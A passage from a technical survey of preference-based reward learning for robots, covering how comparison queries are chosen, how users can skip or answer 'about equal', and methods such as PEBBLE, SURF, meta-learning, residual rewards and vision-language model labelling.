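When Hejna and Sadigh used ensemble disagreement with a person, it often chose clips that looked alike, even though it ranks the pairs in the table sensibly and so should avoid such clips. Hejna and Sadigh doubt that people can accurately compare two clips that differ only slightly in the robot's joint positions.

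The table assumes that the predicted chances match how people would answer, but a neural network's predictions may not. Suppose two clips show a robot arm reaching for a door handle, with its wrist turned two degrees further in one. The clips look the same to a person, but the reward models take the exact joint angles as input. After only a few labels, one model may have learned to reward the extra turn and another to penalize it. If they predict 90% and 10%, the pair has high disagreement and an expected information gain of 0.53 bits. The real gain is zero because the person can only guess.

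Choosing questions by information gain would lead to the same mistake with these models. It favours easy questions only if the program's model of human error is realistic, as Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge. Their model works better partly because the reward depends on a few features that people can mostly see.

Choosing pairs by disagreement can cause problems even when the teacher has no difficulty comparing them. Christiano and colleagues, who call their rule a crude approximation, found that it made training worse than random choice did on some tasks. In the robot tests, each run used 700 labels from an error-free simulated teacher, which can tell any two clips apart, so difficult comparisons can't explain the harm. Perhaps the pairs with the most disagreement contained odd movements that taught the reward model little about ordinary ones. Hejna and Sadigh cite research on programs that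 answer questions about images, in which outliers of this kind hurt active selection. Three reward models may also be too few to measure uncertainty well.

In their own tests with simulated labels, Hejna and Sadigh found that choosing questions by disagreement improved training on some tasks, most of all opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. So this method doesn't reliably improve on random choice, even when the labels are simulated and no question is hard to answer.

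### Letting people skip

To address this, Hejna and Sadigh let their user skip such pairs and showed more pairs chosen at random. They also let the robot practise for longer between rounds of questions.

A simple calculation shows why skipping is better than guessing. Suppose the person can't tell the clips apart in 60% of the pairs. If they skip these pairs, training needs 2.5 times as many queries as it would if they could judge every pair. If they have to guess, half of the guesses are wrong, so 30% of all labels are wrong. By the formula for random mistakes in the section on reliability, training then needs about 6.3 times as many answers. This may overstate the harm, because the formula treats all pairs alike and wrong labels on nearly identical clips may matter less. Even so, skipping keeps meaningless labels out of the reward model's training data.

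Skipped queries still take time. If each query takes 7 seconds, collecting 100 useful answers takes 12 minutes without skips and 29 minutes when the person skips 60% of the queries.

Unlike a skipped pair, an "about equal" answer still contributes to training. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a threshold $\delta$, the smallest difference that a person notices:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\delta + R_B - R_A}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta} - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

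With $\delta = 1$, a person calls two equally good clips "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each clip 27% of the time. If the rewards differ by 3, the chance of "about equal" falls to 10%. When the robot chose questions by information gain, simulated users who had to pick a clip averaged 2.8 to 3.5 wrong answers per run across four tasks. Those who could also answer "about equal" averaged 1.1 to 1.7. When the robot chose questions by volume removal, the averages were 5.1 to 6.0 without the option and 2.0 to 2.8 with it.

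### Do people find the questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues also tested the two rules with people. Fifteen participants judged a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 judged a Fetch robot reaching among obstacles. Participants first ranked plain-language descriptions of the task's features, to help them answer consistently. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had chosen each question.

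After each question, participants rated how easy it was to choose, from 1 to 7, and said whether they could tell the options apart. They found the information gain questions significantly easier than the volume removal questions in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that participants couldn't tell apart, significantly more than information gain did for the car and the tossing robot.

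After those two tasks, participants compared the behaviour that each set of answers had produced, and significantly preferred the behaviour learned from the information gain questions. This is valuable evidence because people judged the result by their own taste, while many studies score the robot against a reward that the researchers chose.

However, the study compared information gain only with volume removal, which has a known flaw, and not with randomly chosen questions. In the simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random choice, so its questions may have been easier mostly because volume removal picks unusually hard ones. The paper also doesn't report how long people took to answer.

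### Making clips that people can tell apart

A selection rule can only choose among the clips that exist. If a robot has settled into one way of walking, the two clips in any pair will look much the same. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the usual practice of updating a single policy a little at a time. It instead trains a new policy from scratch after each update of the reward model and keeps the old ones. Each query then compares a clip from the newest policy with a clip from an earlier one.

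DAPPER also trains a network called a discriminator to predict whether a person can say which of two clips is better. It learns this from earlier queries, including those the person couldn't decide, so an undecided answer still teaches the system something. The new policy then trains on a mixture of two rewards:

$$r = 0.4\,R^H + 0.6\,R^D$$

$R^H$ is the reward learned from the person's preferences, and $R^D$ is higher when the discriminator predicts that the new behaviour will be easy to judge against the old. The discriminator also influences which earlier policy is picked for a comparison, but this seems to matter little. With the formula and setting printed in the paper, the clearest comparison is at most 0.1% more likely to be picked than the least clear one, so the choice is almost random. Most of the benefit must come from making the policies different in the first place.

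Two clips can look very different and still be hard to rank. If the ideal body height for a four-legged robot is 45 cm, a clip showing it at 37 cm looks clearly different from one showing it at 53 cm, but both are 8 cm off. Kadokawa and colleagues therefore measure how much closer one clip is to the ideal than the other.

Five people took part in a test of this measure. Each saw a reference video of a robot with the ideal height and tilt, and below it two clips of the robot walking. They answered 105 queries by choosing the clip closer to the reference or "Can't decide", which took about 7 seconds per query. They judged about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. Once the difference exceeded 0.4 on the paper's scale, all five could decide every time. When they chose a clip, more than 80% of their answers were correct at every level of similarity.

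These figures show how quickly questions become hard, but they come from only five people judging two features against a video. A user without a reference video has to remember what they want as well as see the difference.

Kadokawa and colleagues measured savings with a simulated annotator, not in the human test, which didn't train a robot. The simulated annotator calls a pair undecided whenever the difference is below a threshold, which they set to 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 based on the human answers. DAPPER needed the fewest queries at all three levels. At 0.4, a version without the $R^D$ reward needed more than three times as many, and the methods that compare clips from a single policy didn't learn the task within 2,000 queries. DAPPER's advantage was smaller when the annotator could judge every pair.

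The savings in human time are less certain. In each round of DAPPER, a person answers ten queries in about 70 seconds, and then the system trains an entire policy before the next round. A person who has to stay nearby might prefer to answer more queries with less waiting.

### Changing the scene

*CRED* also varies the robot's surroundings to find better clips. Suppose it's unclear whether a delivery robot's user minds grass or only wants a short route. If the short route is paved, both preferences lead to the same behaviour. In an imagined map where the short route crosses grass, they lead to different routes, so one question can reveal what the user wants.

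The program draws many possible reward weights from its current belief and keeps a subset that differ from each other as much as possible. It plans the best movement for each, then calculates the information gain for every pair of movements. An outer search repeats this in different scenes, changing the positions of objects on a table or the surfaces of streets, and keeps the scene with the most informative pair.

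The user study had 25 participants from a university campus, aged 20 to 39. Each answered 36 queries, six with each of three methods on a tabletop task and the same number on a delivery task. They saw the robot's paths as arrows drawn over the scene. One comparison method chose the most informative pair from random movements in random scenes. The other took its movements from a policy that followed the current best guess of the reward, with some random exploration. The table shows medians.

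| | CRED | Random movements and scenes | Current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the correct reward, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the correct reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The improvement in reward accuracy was statistically significant except in the tabletop comparison with random movements and scenes. That comparison method had been competitive on the delivery task with simulated users, but the paper says people found its paths harder to interpret, a weakness that a test with simulated users alone would have missed.

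The researchers told participants to prefer paths that avoid electronics on the table and asphalt on the street, so a correct reward existed. The results therefore show that six answers can recover a simple, clearly stated preference over a handful of features. People working out their own preferences might answer less consistently. The search is also slow to compute, and the paper doesn't report how long participants waited or took to answer.

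### Telling people what the question is about

People may also answer badly because they don't know which difference to look at. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that someone has taught by demonstration. The teacher may have kept a coffee mug upright but paid little attention to how close it came to a laptop. An existing method detects which features the teacher neglected, and a language model identifies features that don't matter to the task, such as the distance to an apple.

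The robot uses this to adjust its starting belief, which the researchers call an informed prior. It stays confident about features the person taught well, assumes nothing about neglected ones, and expects irrelevant ones to have weights close to zero. Information gain then favours questions about the neglected features, because the robot is uncertain about them. The robot can also use this to explain what it needs, for example by saying that it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asking the person to focus on that.

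In the user study, 12 people tried all four combinations of the informed prior and the explanation. Each combination had two tasks of ten queries, so everyone answered 80 queries. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and a person. In one task, the robot had learned nothing reliable about the laptop, and in the other, nothing reliable about the person.

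After ten queries, the informed prior and the explanation had each significantly improved the learned reward, by similar amounts when used alone. Using both improved it by more than the two separate gains combined. Only the explanation reduced the perceived workload.

| | Workload, from 0 to 100 | Average rank, from 1 (best) to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Informed prior only | 25.1 | 3.00 |
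| Explanation only | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Both | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Participants also found queries with explanations easier to answer and better understood the purpose of those queries. But they did not feel significantly more able to express what the robot needed to learn, and the differences in rank could be due to chance. One participant wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others, and another "liked balancing" the features without help.

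The simulations suggest these complaints point to a real problem. When demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward got worse as the questions continued. If people always judge by distance to the laptop, the robot learns that this distance matters but not when to move closer to the laptop to keep the mug steadier. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but have not tested this with people.

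In the study, the robot also had help it wouldn't have in a home. A program supplied the flawed demonstrations, and the researchers told the system which feature those demonstrations neglected. When the system has to identify the neglected feature itself, it can wrongly discard something the person taught well.

### When is choosing better than chance?

In simulations, choosing queries by information gain usually works better than choosing the same number at random, if the reward depends on a few known features and the starting belief is reasonable. Across the 20 simulated set-ups that Merker and colleagues tested, the informed prior also outperformed ordinary information gain by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten.

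A bad starting belief can remove most of the benefit of choosing questions carefully. In a kitchen test with a simulated teacher, a robot arm carried a knife past a cat and a stove. When the demonstrations had neglected the cat, the arm still carried the knife too close to it after ten queries, whether it chose them by ordinary information gain or at random. When the demonstrations had neglected only the direction of the blade, all the methods did about equally well, because the blade's direction varied so much across the recordings that even random pairs often showed the difference.

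The evidence is weaker for neural reward models. Choosing queries by disagreement improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others, even with error-free answers. Among the studies with people, CRED provides the best evidence that selection improves learning per query, but both methods it was compared with differed from it in how they produced movements. None of the user studies above reports having people compare pairs drawn purely at random, so they can't show how much selection itself contributes.

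Winning per minute is harder. Suppose an answered query improves the robot by an average amount $g$, the person skips a share $s$ of queries, and each query takes $t$ seconds, including any wait for the program to find the pair. Choosing saves human time if

$$\frac{g_{\text{chosen}}\,(1-s_{\text{chosen}})}{t_{\text{chosen}}} > \frac{g_{\text{random}}\,(1-s_{\text{random}})}{t_{\text{random}}}$$

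Suppose people skip 20% of random pairs and spend 4 seconds on each query, but skip 60% of chosen pairs and spend 7 seconds. The robot learns more per query from chosen pairs if each answer teaches it more than twice as much as an answer about a random pair. For it to learn more per minute, each answer must teach it more than 3.5 times as much. A method that triples the value of an answer would therefore look better than random selection in a plot of learning against number of queries, even though the robot would learn less per minute of the person's time.

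None of these studies timed chosen and random pairs separately. Hejna and Sadigh's session times include training, so they don't provide that comparison either. On this evidence, choosing pairs by information gain probably saves time when people can see the features that matter and the program finds its next pair quickly. People did rate its questions as easier than those from volume removal. Choosing pairs by disagreement between neural networks is unlikely to help once the robot's clips start to look alike, unless the program also filters out pairs that people can't judge.

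A program can include time directly when it chooses a question. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's information gain and stop asking when every query's penalty exceeds its gain. With a penalty of 0.01 bits per query, the robot would ask about the clearly different clips in the example above but not the similar ones. They prove that this stopping rule is optimal if the model is right, because earlier answers can only reduce how much information later ones add. In the main paper's simulations, the penalty depended on how clearly a single feature separated the two clips, and the researchers tuned its level on simulated users. With a real user, the penalty could be based on the expected answering time, but someone would still have to decide how many bits a minute of that person's time is worth.

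## How can a robot learn from fewer answers?

Well-chosen questions save time only if each answer teaches the robot enough to make up for the extra seconds it takes. A robot can also rely less on the user's answers by exploring on its own, building on tasks it has already learned, starting from a rough reward formula, or getting labels from an AI model.

### Exploring before the first query

A robot with a random policy mostly twitches or falls over. If the first queries show this behaviour, the person has to compare one kind of twitching with another, and the reward model learns little about useful movement from the answers.

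PEBBLE therefore lets the robot explore before anyone answers. For the first 10,000 time steps, the robot gets a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t$ is the list of numbers that describes the robot's situation at step $t$, such as its joint angles and speeds, and $s_t^{k}$ is the $k$-th closest state among those it has already visited. The reward is 0 if that state is 1 unit away and −2.3 if it is 0.1 units away, so the robot earns more by moving into states unlike those it has already visited. By the time the person sees the first pair, the clips show a wider range of behaviour, which makes them easier to tell apart and lets each answer cover more of what the robot might do.

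Exploring unfamiliar states helps only if it leads to useful behaviour. That is plausible for a walking robot, which has to get off the floor to find new positions. But a robot arm that is supposed to open a drawer can keep finding new positions in empty air without ever opening it. Hejna and Sadigh found that exploration made little difference on robot-arm tasks and left it out of their experiments, including their runs of PEBBLE. They suggest that a running robot can quickly explore enough of the relevant states, while an arm has to reach an object and then do something with it.

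Exploration takes no human time in a simulator, but a physical robot needs real time to explore and may need supervision. Rewarding the robot for reaching unfamiliar states can also encourage it to cause damage, such as by knocking over a glass.

### Rescoring old experience

PEBBLE also stores the robot's past steps and keeps training on them, so the robot learns more from each hour of practice. The 2017 method trained the policy only on its most recent behaviour and then discarded that data.

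Stored rewards go out of date because the reward model keeps changing. Suppose an early model gives a reward of 0.8 to a step in which a walking robot leans far forward, because leaning often came before forward movement in the first few clips. After more labels, the model gives the same step 0.1. If the stored reward stays at 0.8, the policy keeps learning to lean. PEBBLE avoids this by recalculating every stored reward each time it refits the reward model.

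One new answer can change the reward model's scores for everything the robot has done so far, so the policy needs less new practice to improve. This saves labels because people answer queries throughout training, and a robot that learns slowly spends longer in situations that the reward model has to learn about. Rescoring assumes that the old experience still applies. If someone moves the sofa, a new score won't correct stored steps in which the robot drove through the sofa's new position.

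Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three simulated robots that had to walk or run, with ten runs each. With 1,400 answers from an error-free simulated teacher, the robots did as well as robots trained on the true reward with the same learning algorithm. An updated version of the 2017 method received up to 2,100 answers and still did worse than its own learning algorithm did with the true reward. The two methods also chose their queries differently, so exploration and rescoring may not account for the whole difference.

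A separate test on the four-legged robot gives clearer evidence. Rescoring alone improved performance a great deal, and exploration improved it further. Adding exploration to the older method also helped on two of the three robots.

### Letting the reward model label the easy pairs

The robot's stored experience contains far more pairs of clips than anyone will ever label. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, let the reward model label some of them itself. At each feedback session, their program draws ten times as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones. If the reward model is confident enough about a pair, its prediction becomes a label, called a pseudo-label. The total loss is

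$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pseudo}}$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 and the second term includes only pairs for which the model gives one clip a chance of more than 99% (99.9% on some tasks). By the Bradley-Terry formula, the two clips' total rewards must differ by at least 4.6 for 99% and by 6.9 for 99.9%.

Training on these labels would change little by itself, because the model already predicts them almost perfectly. The gradient's size is at most 0.01 for such a pair, compared with 0.5 for a pair the model rates as 50-50. SURF therefore keeps only a random stretch of each clip and gives the shorter pair the label of the full one. The model may be less confident about the shorter pair, so training on it can change the model more. Both stretches have the same length, because a longer one would have more steps over which to collect reward.

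The program also crops the pairs that the person labelled, so one answer supplies many slightly different training examples. Park and colleagues expect people to keep the same preference when a clip starts a little later or ends a little earlier. This is usually reasonable, but if an arm drops a cup in the last half second, a crop that ends before the drop still carries the label "worse".

On one difficult robot-arm task, SURF reached a success rate of nearly 100% with a few hundred queries, while PEBBLE alone reached about 50%. Other tasks needed more queries, with budgets of 2,000 for pressing a button and 5,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. The answers came from a simulated teacher that always followed the true reward.

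That teacher couldn't reveal SURF's main weakness, which is that a reward model can be confident and wrong. If the user's answers share a mistake, pseudo-labels repeat it in thousands of examples without adding any information from the user that could correct it.

A newer method, from Yang and colleagues, trains a network on recordings without rewards or labels before people give any answers. The network learns which states tend to follow from each action, and it describes each state with a list of numbers. The method assumes that any reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, so people's answers are mainly needed to determine the weights, typically a few hundred, though the full method also adjusts the network.

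Reducing the number of simulated labels from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10% on four tasks with the four-legged robot. However, the recordings must already cover the behaviour the user wants. In a simple task where a simulated point has to move to a corner, the method scored 927 for the top-left corner and 6 for the bottom-right. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to the point rarely visiting the bottom-right corner in the recordings, although the labels also contained too little information about that corner.

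### Learning from earlier tasks

Tasks often have parts in common. To open a window, a drawer or a door, a robot arm has to reach the handle and then move it the right way. Hejna and Sadigh use this overlap to prepare a reward model before the user answers any questions.

Model-agnostic meta-learning uses the earlier tasks to find starting weights from which a reward model can learn any of them in a few training steps. The starting weights don't have to be right for any one task, whereas a single reward model trained on all the earlier tasks would not work well if the tasks had opposite goals, such as an open window and a closed one.

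For each earlier task $i$ with labels $D_i$, an inner update takes a small step from the starting weights $\psi$ toward that task:

$$\psi_i' = \psi - \alpha\,\nabla_{\psi} \mathcal{L}(\psi, D_i)$$

An outer update then checks how well these adapted weights predict the task's labels and changes the starting weights to improve the result:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\,\nabla_{\psi} \sum_i \mathcal{L}(\psi_i', D_i)$$

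The step sizes are $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The outer update uses the loss after the inner step, so it favors starting weights that adapt well, even if they predict badly before that step.

When the robot meets a new task, it asks the user a small batch of questions, usually 8 to 20 in the arm experiments. The program adapts the reward model to the answers in at most 40 steps. If the model still predicts fewer than 95% of the labels correctly, the program switches to ordinary training. After the next batch, the program starts again from the pre-trained weights and adapts them to all the answers collected so far.

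The reset matters because the outer update prepared only the starting weights for quick learning. Without the reset, each round would begin from weights already fitted to earlier answers, many of which were about clips in which the arm hadn't yet touched the object. Hejna and Sadigh tested a version that used the pre-trained weights once and then trained normally. This version generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the one with resets.

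They trained on ten earlier tasks and tested on six new ones from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. The budgets for the new tasks were 200 to 2,500 simulated answers, a twentieth of PEBBLE's maximum. The arm reached a success rate near 100% on almost all of them, and it ended below a robot trained on the true reward only on button pressing. With half as many answers again, performance was nearly the same on three of the six tasks.

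PEBBLE learned no meaningful policy from the reduced numbers of answers, so the reduction is real for these tasks. It may be less than twentyfold, however, because PEBBLE may not have needed the maximum number of answers it was allowed.

### What the earlier labels cost

The ten earlier tasks came in 25 variations each, with different positions for the objects and goals. Each variation had 6,000 labels, for a total of 1.5 million. A program calculated the labels from the known rewards, so they took no human time. At 4 seconds per label, people would have needed almost 1,700 hours to give them.

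For opening a drawer, the method needs 24,000 fewer answers than PEBBLE's maximum. If people had to label the earlier tasks, the robot would have to learn more than 60 such new tasks before the method saved as many answers as the earlier tasks required. A manufacturer could collect those earlier answers once and share the reward model among all its customers, but a single user could not.

Hejna and Sadigh suggest a way to label clips without asking people. If a robot already has a policy for opening drawers, a program can label that policy's clips as better examples of drawer opening than clips from policies for other tasks. This requires somebody to have already taught the robot those tasks. The researchers' own recordings also came almost entirely from scripted policies that could do the tasks, with some random movement added.

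The new task must also resemble the old ones. It has to use the same kinds of observations and actions, so labels for an arm won't help a walking robot. If the task is very different, Hejna and Sadigh expect that training a reward model from scratch would work better than adapting one, but they did not test this. Their test tasks were similar to the pre-training tasks. In one, Cheetah had to run at 1.5 metres per second after pre-training on ten other speeds between 0.25 and 2.75. It learned to do so from about 100 simulated answers, while PEBBLE did much worse even with 1,000.

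Pre-training a reward model can mislead the robot even when the earlier tasks are similar to the new one. A robot arm can close a door by slamming into it. When an expert taught this task, PEBBLE made some progress, probably by finding that shortcut, but the pre-trained reward model encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first. The researchers list this as a case where pre-training restricted the reward model too much. A user might well prefer the gentler method, but here the preference came from the earlier tasks, not from the user.

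On a physical arm, the method beat PEBBLE but was not always accurate. The researchers trained policies in simulation with simulated answers, then had the arm push a 5-centimetre block towards two goals. On average, the block ended up 6 centimetres from one goal and 19 from the other, compared with 17 and 28 for PEBBLE.

### Starting from a rough reward

People who can't write a complete reward formula can often write part of one. For a robot that should open a window, "move the hand toward the handle" is a reasonable start. *Residual Reward Models* keeps such a starting reward fixed and uses people's answers only to correct it:

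$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'_{\psi}(s,a,r^0(s,a))$$

Here $r^0$ is the starting reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $r'_{\psi}$ is a neural network that outputs a correction between −1 and 1. Suppose the starting reward is minus the distance to the handle in metres, so it is −0.3 when the hand is 0.3 metres away. If the network has learned from the answers to add 0.8 because the window is sliding open, the total reward is 0.5. The total rewards of the two clips then go into the Bradley-Terry formula.

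The user's answers now only have to teach the robot what to do once it reaches the window, not how to approach it. The robot also heads for the handle from the start, so even the first queries show relevant behaviour. This replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase.

The researchers tested three kinds of starting reward: a short handwritten formula, code written by the language model GPT-5, and a reward learned from recorded demonstrations. All three beat PEBBLE on the simulated arm tasks. In tests on two of these tasks, the starting reward alone gave a success rate of at most 60%, and adding the learned correction raised it to 100%.

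The advantage was largest when answers were scarce. With 5 answers per round instead of 50, or 500 in total instead of 5,000, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, but with a hand-written or GPT-5 starting reward, the success rate stayed at 85% or more. A simulated teacher gave the answers in these tests.

A starting reward also limits the damage from wrong answers. The table shows success rates for pressing a button when the simulated teacher flipped some of its labels.

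| Starting reward | 10% of labels flipped | 15% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None (an existing method) | 16% | 2% |
| Hand-written formula | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5 code | 91% | 49% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 47% | 29% |

From one column to the other, five more wrong labels per hundred cut the hand-written formula's success rate by more than half, so a good starting point doesn't make up for careless answers.

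### When the starting reward is wrong

The method can sometimes recover from a starting reward that favors the wrong behavior. The researchers reversed the sign of the button formula, so the robot got more reward for staying away from the button. It still reached a 100% success rate. The correction network takes the starting reward as an input, so it can learn that lower values are better. On a door-unlocking task, however, the robot learned more slowly with a reversed formula than with PEBBLE, which has no starting reward.

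The correction can only range from −1 to 1, so a starting reward that ranged from −10 to 10 would overwhelm it. The program therefore scales down starting rewards that vary too much.

A formula that looks sensible can also slow learning. For a two-legged walker, GPT-5 wrote a reward that added points for speed, upright posture and height. A robot standing still at the right height earned half the maximum, so it first had to learn from the answers that standing still wasn't the goal. The robot learned faster from a much simpler formula that only penalized leaning.

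When the researchers took a starting reward learned from demonstrations and retrained it on the user's answers, the success rate at pressing a button stalled at 20%, compared with 100% when they kept the reward fixed and learned a correction to it. Switching from demonstrations to comparisons changed the training objective, and the updates to the network shrank almost to nothing. Hejna and Sadigh's method may avoid this problem because it uses comparisons both before and after the new task begins.

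### Five volunteers and an open window

The researchers compared this method with PEBBLE using answers from their five volunteers, who taught a simulated arm to open a window. Each run used 400 queries, in rounds of 20 spread over the first 200,000 steps of practice. The starting reward was the distance between the hand and the handle. With this starting reward, the arm learned faster and opened the window more often than with PEBBLE on the same number of answers.

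The volunteers' answers are better evidence than a simulated teacher can provide, because they contained people's own mistakes and tastes. The reward totals on the volunteers' screens helped with both methods, so they don't undermine the comparison. But users without them might need more than 400 answers.

The policies tested on a physical arm were trained in simulation with labels calculated by a program, so these tests provide no further evidence about people. In the hardest task, lifting a cube and carrying it to a goal, the arm succeeded 85% of the time after 600,000 steps of simulated practice, while PEBBLE never succeeded. At 50 labels every 5,000 steps, this training required about 6,000 labels. The starting reward made learning possible in that time, but 6,000 answers are still far more than one person could reasonably give.

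### Labels from AI models

Vision-language models, which can interpret images, can also label queries. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) introduced a version of this method that several later studies build on. Someone writes the goal, such as "open the drawer". A program then gives the model two images from the robot's practice and prompts it to pick the one closer to the goal. If the model picks neither, the program discards the pair. Otherwise, it trains the reward model on the answer as if it came from a person.

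Judged by the benchmark's reward, the model's labels were right more often than wrong on every task. A later paper, *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), reran the method and got similar results on sweeping an object into a hole and opening a drawer, but lower results on a soccer task.

Accuracy varies a lot with the model and the task. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 pairs of images for each task. Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash chose the right image more than 70% of the time on every task, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-4.1-nano did noticeably worse on most. Some small open models did very well on particular tasks but not overall. Phi-3.5-Vision, for example, scored 90% on milking a cow and shearing a sheep in a video game.

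These figures measure agreement with answers the researchers constructed, half of them for each image, not agreement with people. The expert in the drone study agreed with a reward formula on only 61% of pairs, so 70% isn't obviously worse than a person would do, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Newer models may do better.

An AI model can provide extra labels without taking any of the user's time, but extra labels make up only for random errors, and AI models also make consistent ones. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) showed small vision-language models each pair of images in both orders, for a total of 10,000 comparisons per task. On four Meta-World tasks, the models chose the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of what it showed.

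The better image comes second in half of these comparisons. A model that picks the second image 80% of the time must be wrong in at least 30% of them, so its accuracy can't exceed 70%. Asking about each pair in both orders and keeping only the consistent answers would remove this bias, but would leave at most 40% of the pairs.

The same paper describes a way to limit the damage when labels are poor. It keeps the task's own reward, which mostly says whether the robot has succeeded, and uses the model's labels to learn a score $\Phi$ for each state. Moving from state $s$ to the next state $s'$ earns an extra

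$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count less. What the robot gains by entering a high-scoring state, it essentially loses again by leaving, so a bad score can mislead it for a while but doesn't change which policy is best. With nearly random labels, robots trained this way did no worse than robots trained on the task reward alone, while RL-VLM-F did. The method needs a reliable signal of success, however, which a user's own task may not have.

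A still image also leaves out how the robot moved. A cup on the table looks the same whether the arm put it down gently or slammed it down. *VARP* (2025) partly addresses this by drawing the robot's path as a sketch, so the model can judge the route as well as the result. The sketch still wouldn't show everything a person might notice in a video, such as a sudden jerk.

Kadokawa and colleagues tried a model in place of their human annotators and let it answer that the result was uncertain. They warn that such models are often overconfident when they choose. This is a particular problem for DAPPER, which uses undecided answers to learn which clips people can tell apart.

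### Asking people only about the doubtful pairs

A program can let a model label most pairs and ask a person about the rest. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler kind of vision-language model, which scores how well an image matches a sentence such as "open the door". The program adds up the scores over each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as better. These scores are rough, and even in a perfect attempt at opening a door, they didn't rise steadily as the door opened.

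The program then calculates the reward model's training loss for each label, $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the model's predicted chance of that label. It accepts labels with a low loss and reverses those with a very high loss, assuming they are wrong. It sends a random selection of the pairs in between to a person, up to a fixed limit. The person's answers train the reward model and adapt the vision-language model to the robot's surroundings.

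Ghosh and colleagues report matching or beating existing methods on five simulated arm tasks with up to half as many human labels. Researchers usually generate labels for such tasks from the known reward, so this result doesn't show how much time real users would save. People may also find the pairs that confuse both models hard to compare, and so take longer to answer.

Both models can also make the same mistake. The reward model learns mostly from the vision-language model's labels, so if those labels consistently fail to reflect how hard the robot presses, the reward model's predictions will soon match them. The program will then accept the labels and never ask the person about force.

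### What the user still has to provide

A model can detect from an image whether a drawer is open, but not whether this particular user wants the robot to open it slowly because a baby is asleep next door. If two users give the robot the same instruction but want different things, a model will produce the same labels for both.

Users can put some of their preferences into words. In *PrefCLM* (2024), several language models judged the robot's behaviour and changed their criteria in response to users' comments. Participants watched a physical arm run the learned policy on three occasions, with about two hours of training before each, and commented on what they saw. One said the robot felt "more aligned with what I wanted after each of my comments". The language models could do the labelling, but participants still had to supply the preferences and wait for the robot to train.

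In the Pittsburgh study, the language model needed more than people's comments to produce rules. Shankar and colleagues also gave it details from an interview about each user's abilities and equipment, and a list of the task's stages and the settings it could change. Researchers can prepare that list in advance.

Words work well for preferences such as "keep further away from me". They work less well for movements that people can recognize but not describe, which are the main reason for comparing clips. Users also may not know what they want until they see the robot do something else. In both cases, users still have to judge the robot's behaviour themselves.

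### What each method needs instead

The table compares the approaches by the information they use in place of some of the user's answers.

| Study | What replaces answers | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The robot's own exploration and stored experience | Exploration never reaches the objects that matter |
| Park and colleagues | The reward model's confident predictions | The predictions are confident but wrong |
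| Hejna and Sadigh | Related tasks that the robot can already do, with labels | The new task is unlike the earlier ones |
| *Residual Reward Models* | A rough formula, generated code or demonstrations | The starting reward favours the wrong behaviour |
| *RL-VLM-F* | A written goal and images of the robot | The difference is a matter of taste or doesn't show in an image |

A user at home can easily write down a goal, and the robot can store its experience without help. Few users could provide ten solved tasks or a formula based on the position of the robot's hand, but a manufacturer could provide both before selling the robot. The robot could then ask the user a small number of questions, mostly about personal preferences, as long as its earlier training hasn't locked in the behaviour the user wants to change.

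Researchers can also combine the methods. For example, adding a starting reward improved SURF in simulation. But two methods that each reduce the number of answers tenfold won't necessarily reduce it a hundredfold together. Exploration, pre-training and a starting reward all help the robot show relevant behaviour early, so they may make many of the same answers unnecessary.

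## Can one answer tell the robot more than which clip is better?

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. It carries the full bit only if the robot had assigned both answers equal probability and the person never makes mistakes. If the robot could already predict the answer with 90% confidence, it learns 0.47 bits on average.

Other kinds of answer have higher limits. An answer with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits.

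| What the person gives | Possible answers | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| The better of two clips | 2 | 1 bit |
| The better of two clips, or "about equal" | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| The best of five clips | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| One to five stars for one clip | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| A ranking of three clips | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| The better of two clips on each of five criteria | 32 | 5 bits |

The results of one simulated test roughly matched these limits. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) found that a program learned about as much from a ranking of three options as from a choice of the best of five.

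One bit per answer can also be enough. In principle, ten error-free answers could single out one of 1,024 possible rewards if each question ruled out half of those remaining. Training takes far more answers because such questions are hard to find and people can't always answer them. A richer answer therefore saves time only if it teaches the robot more per minute and people can give it reliably.

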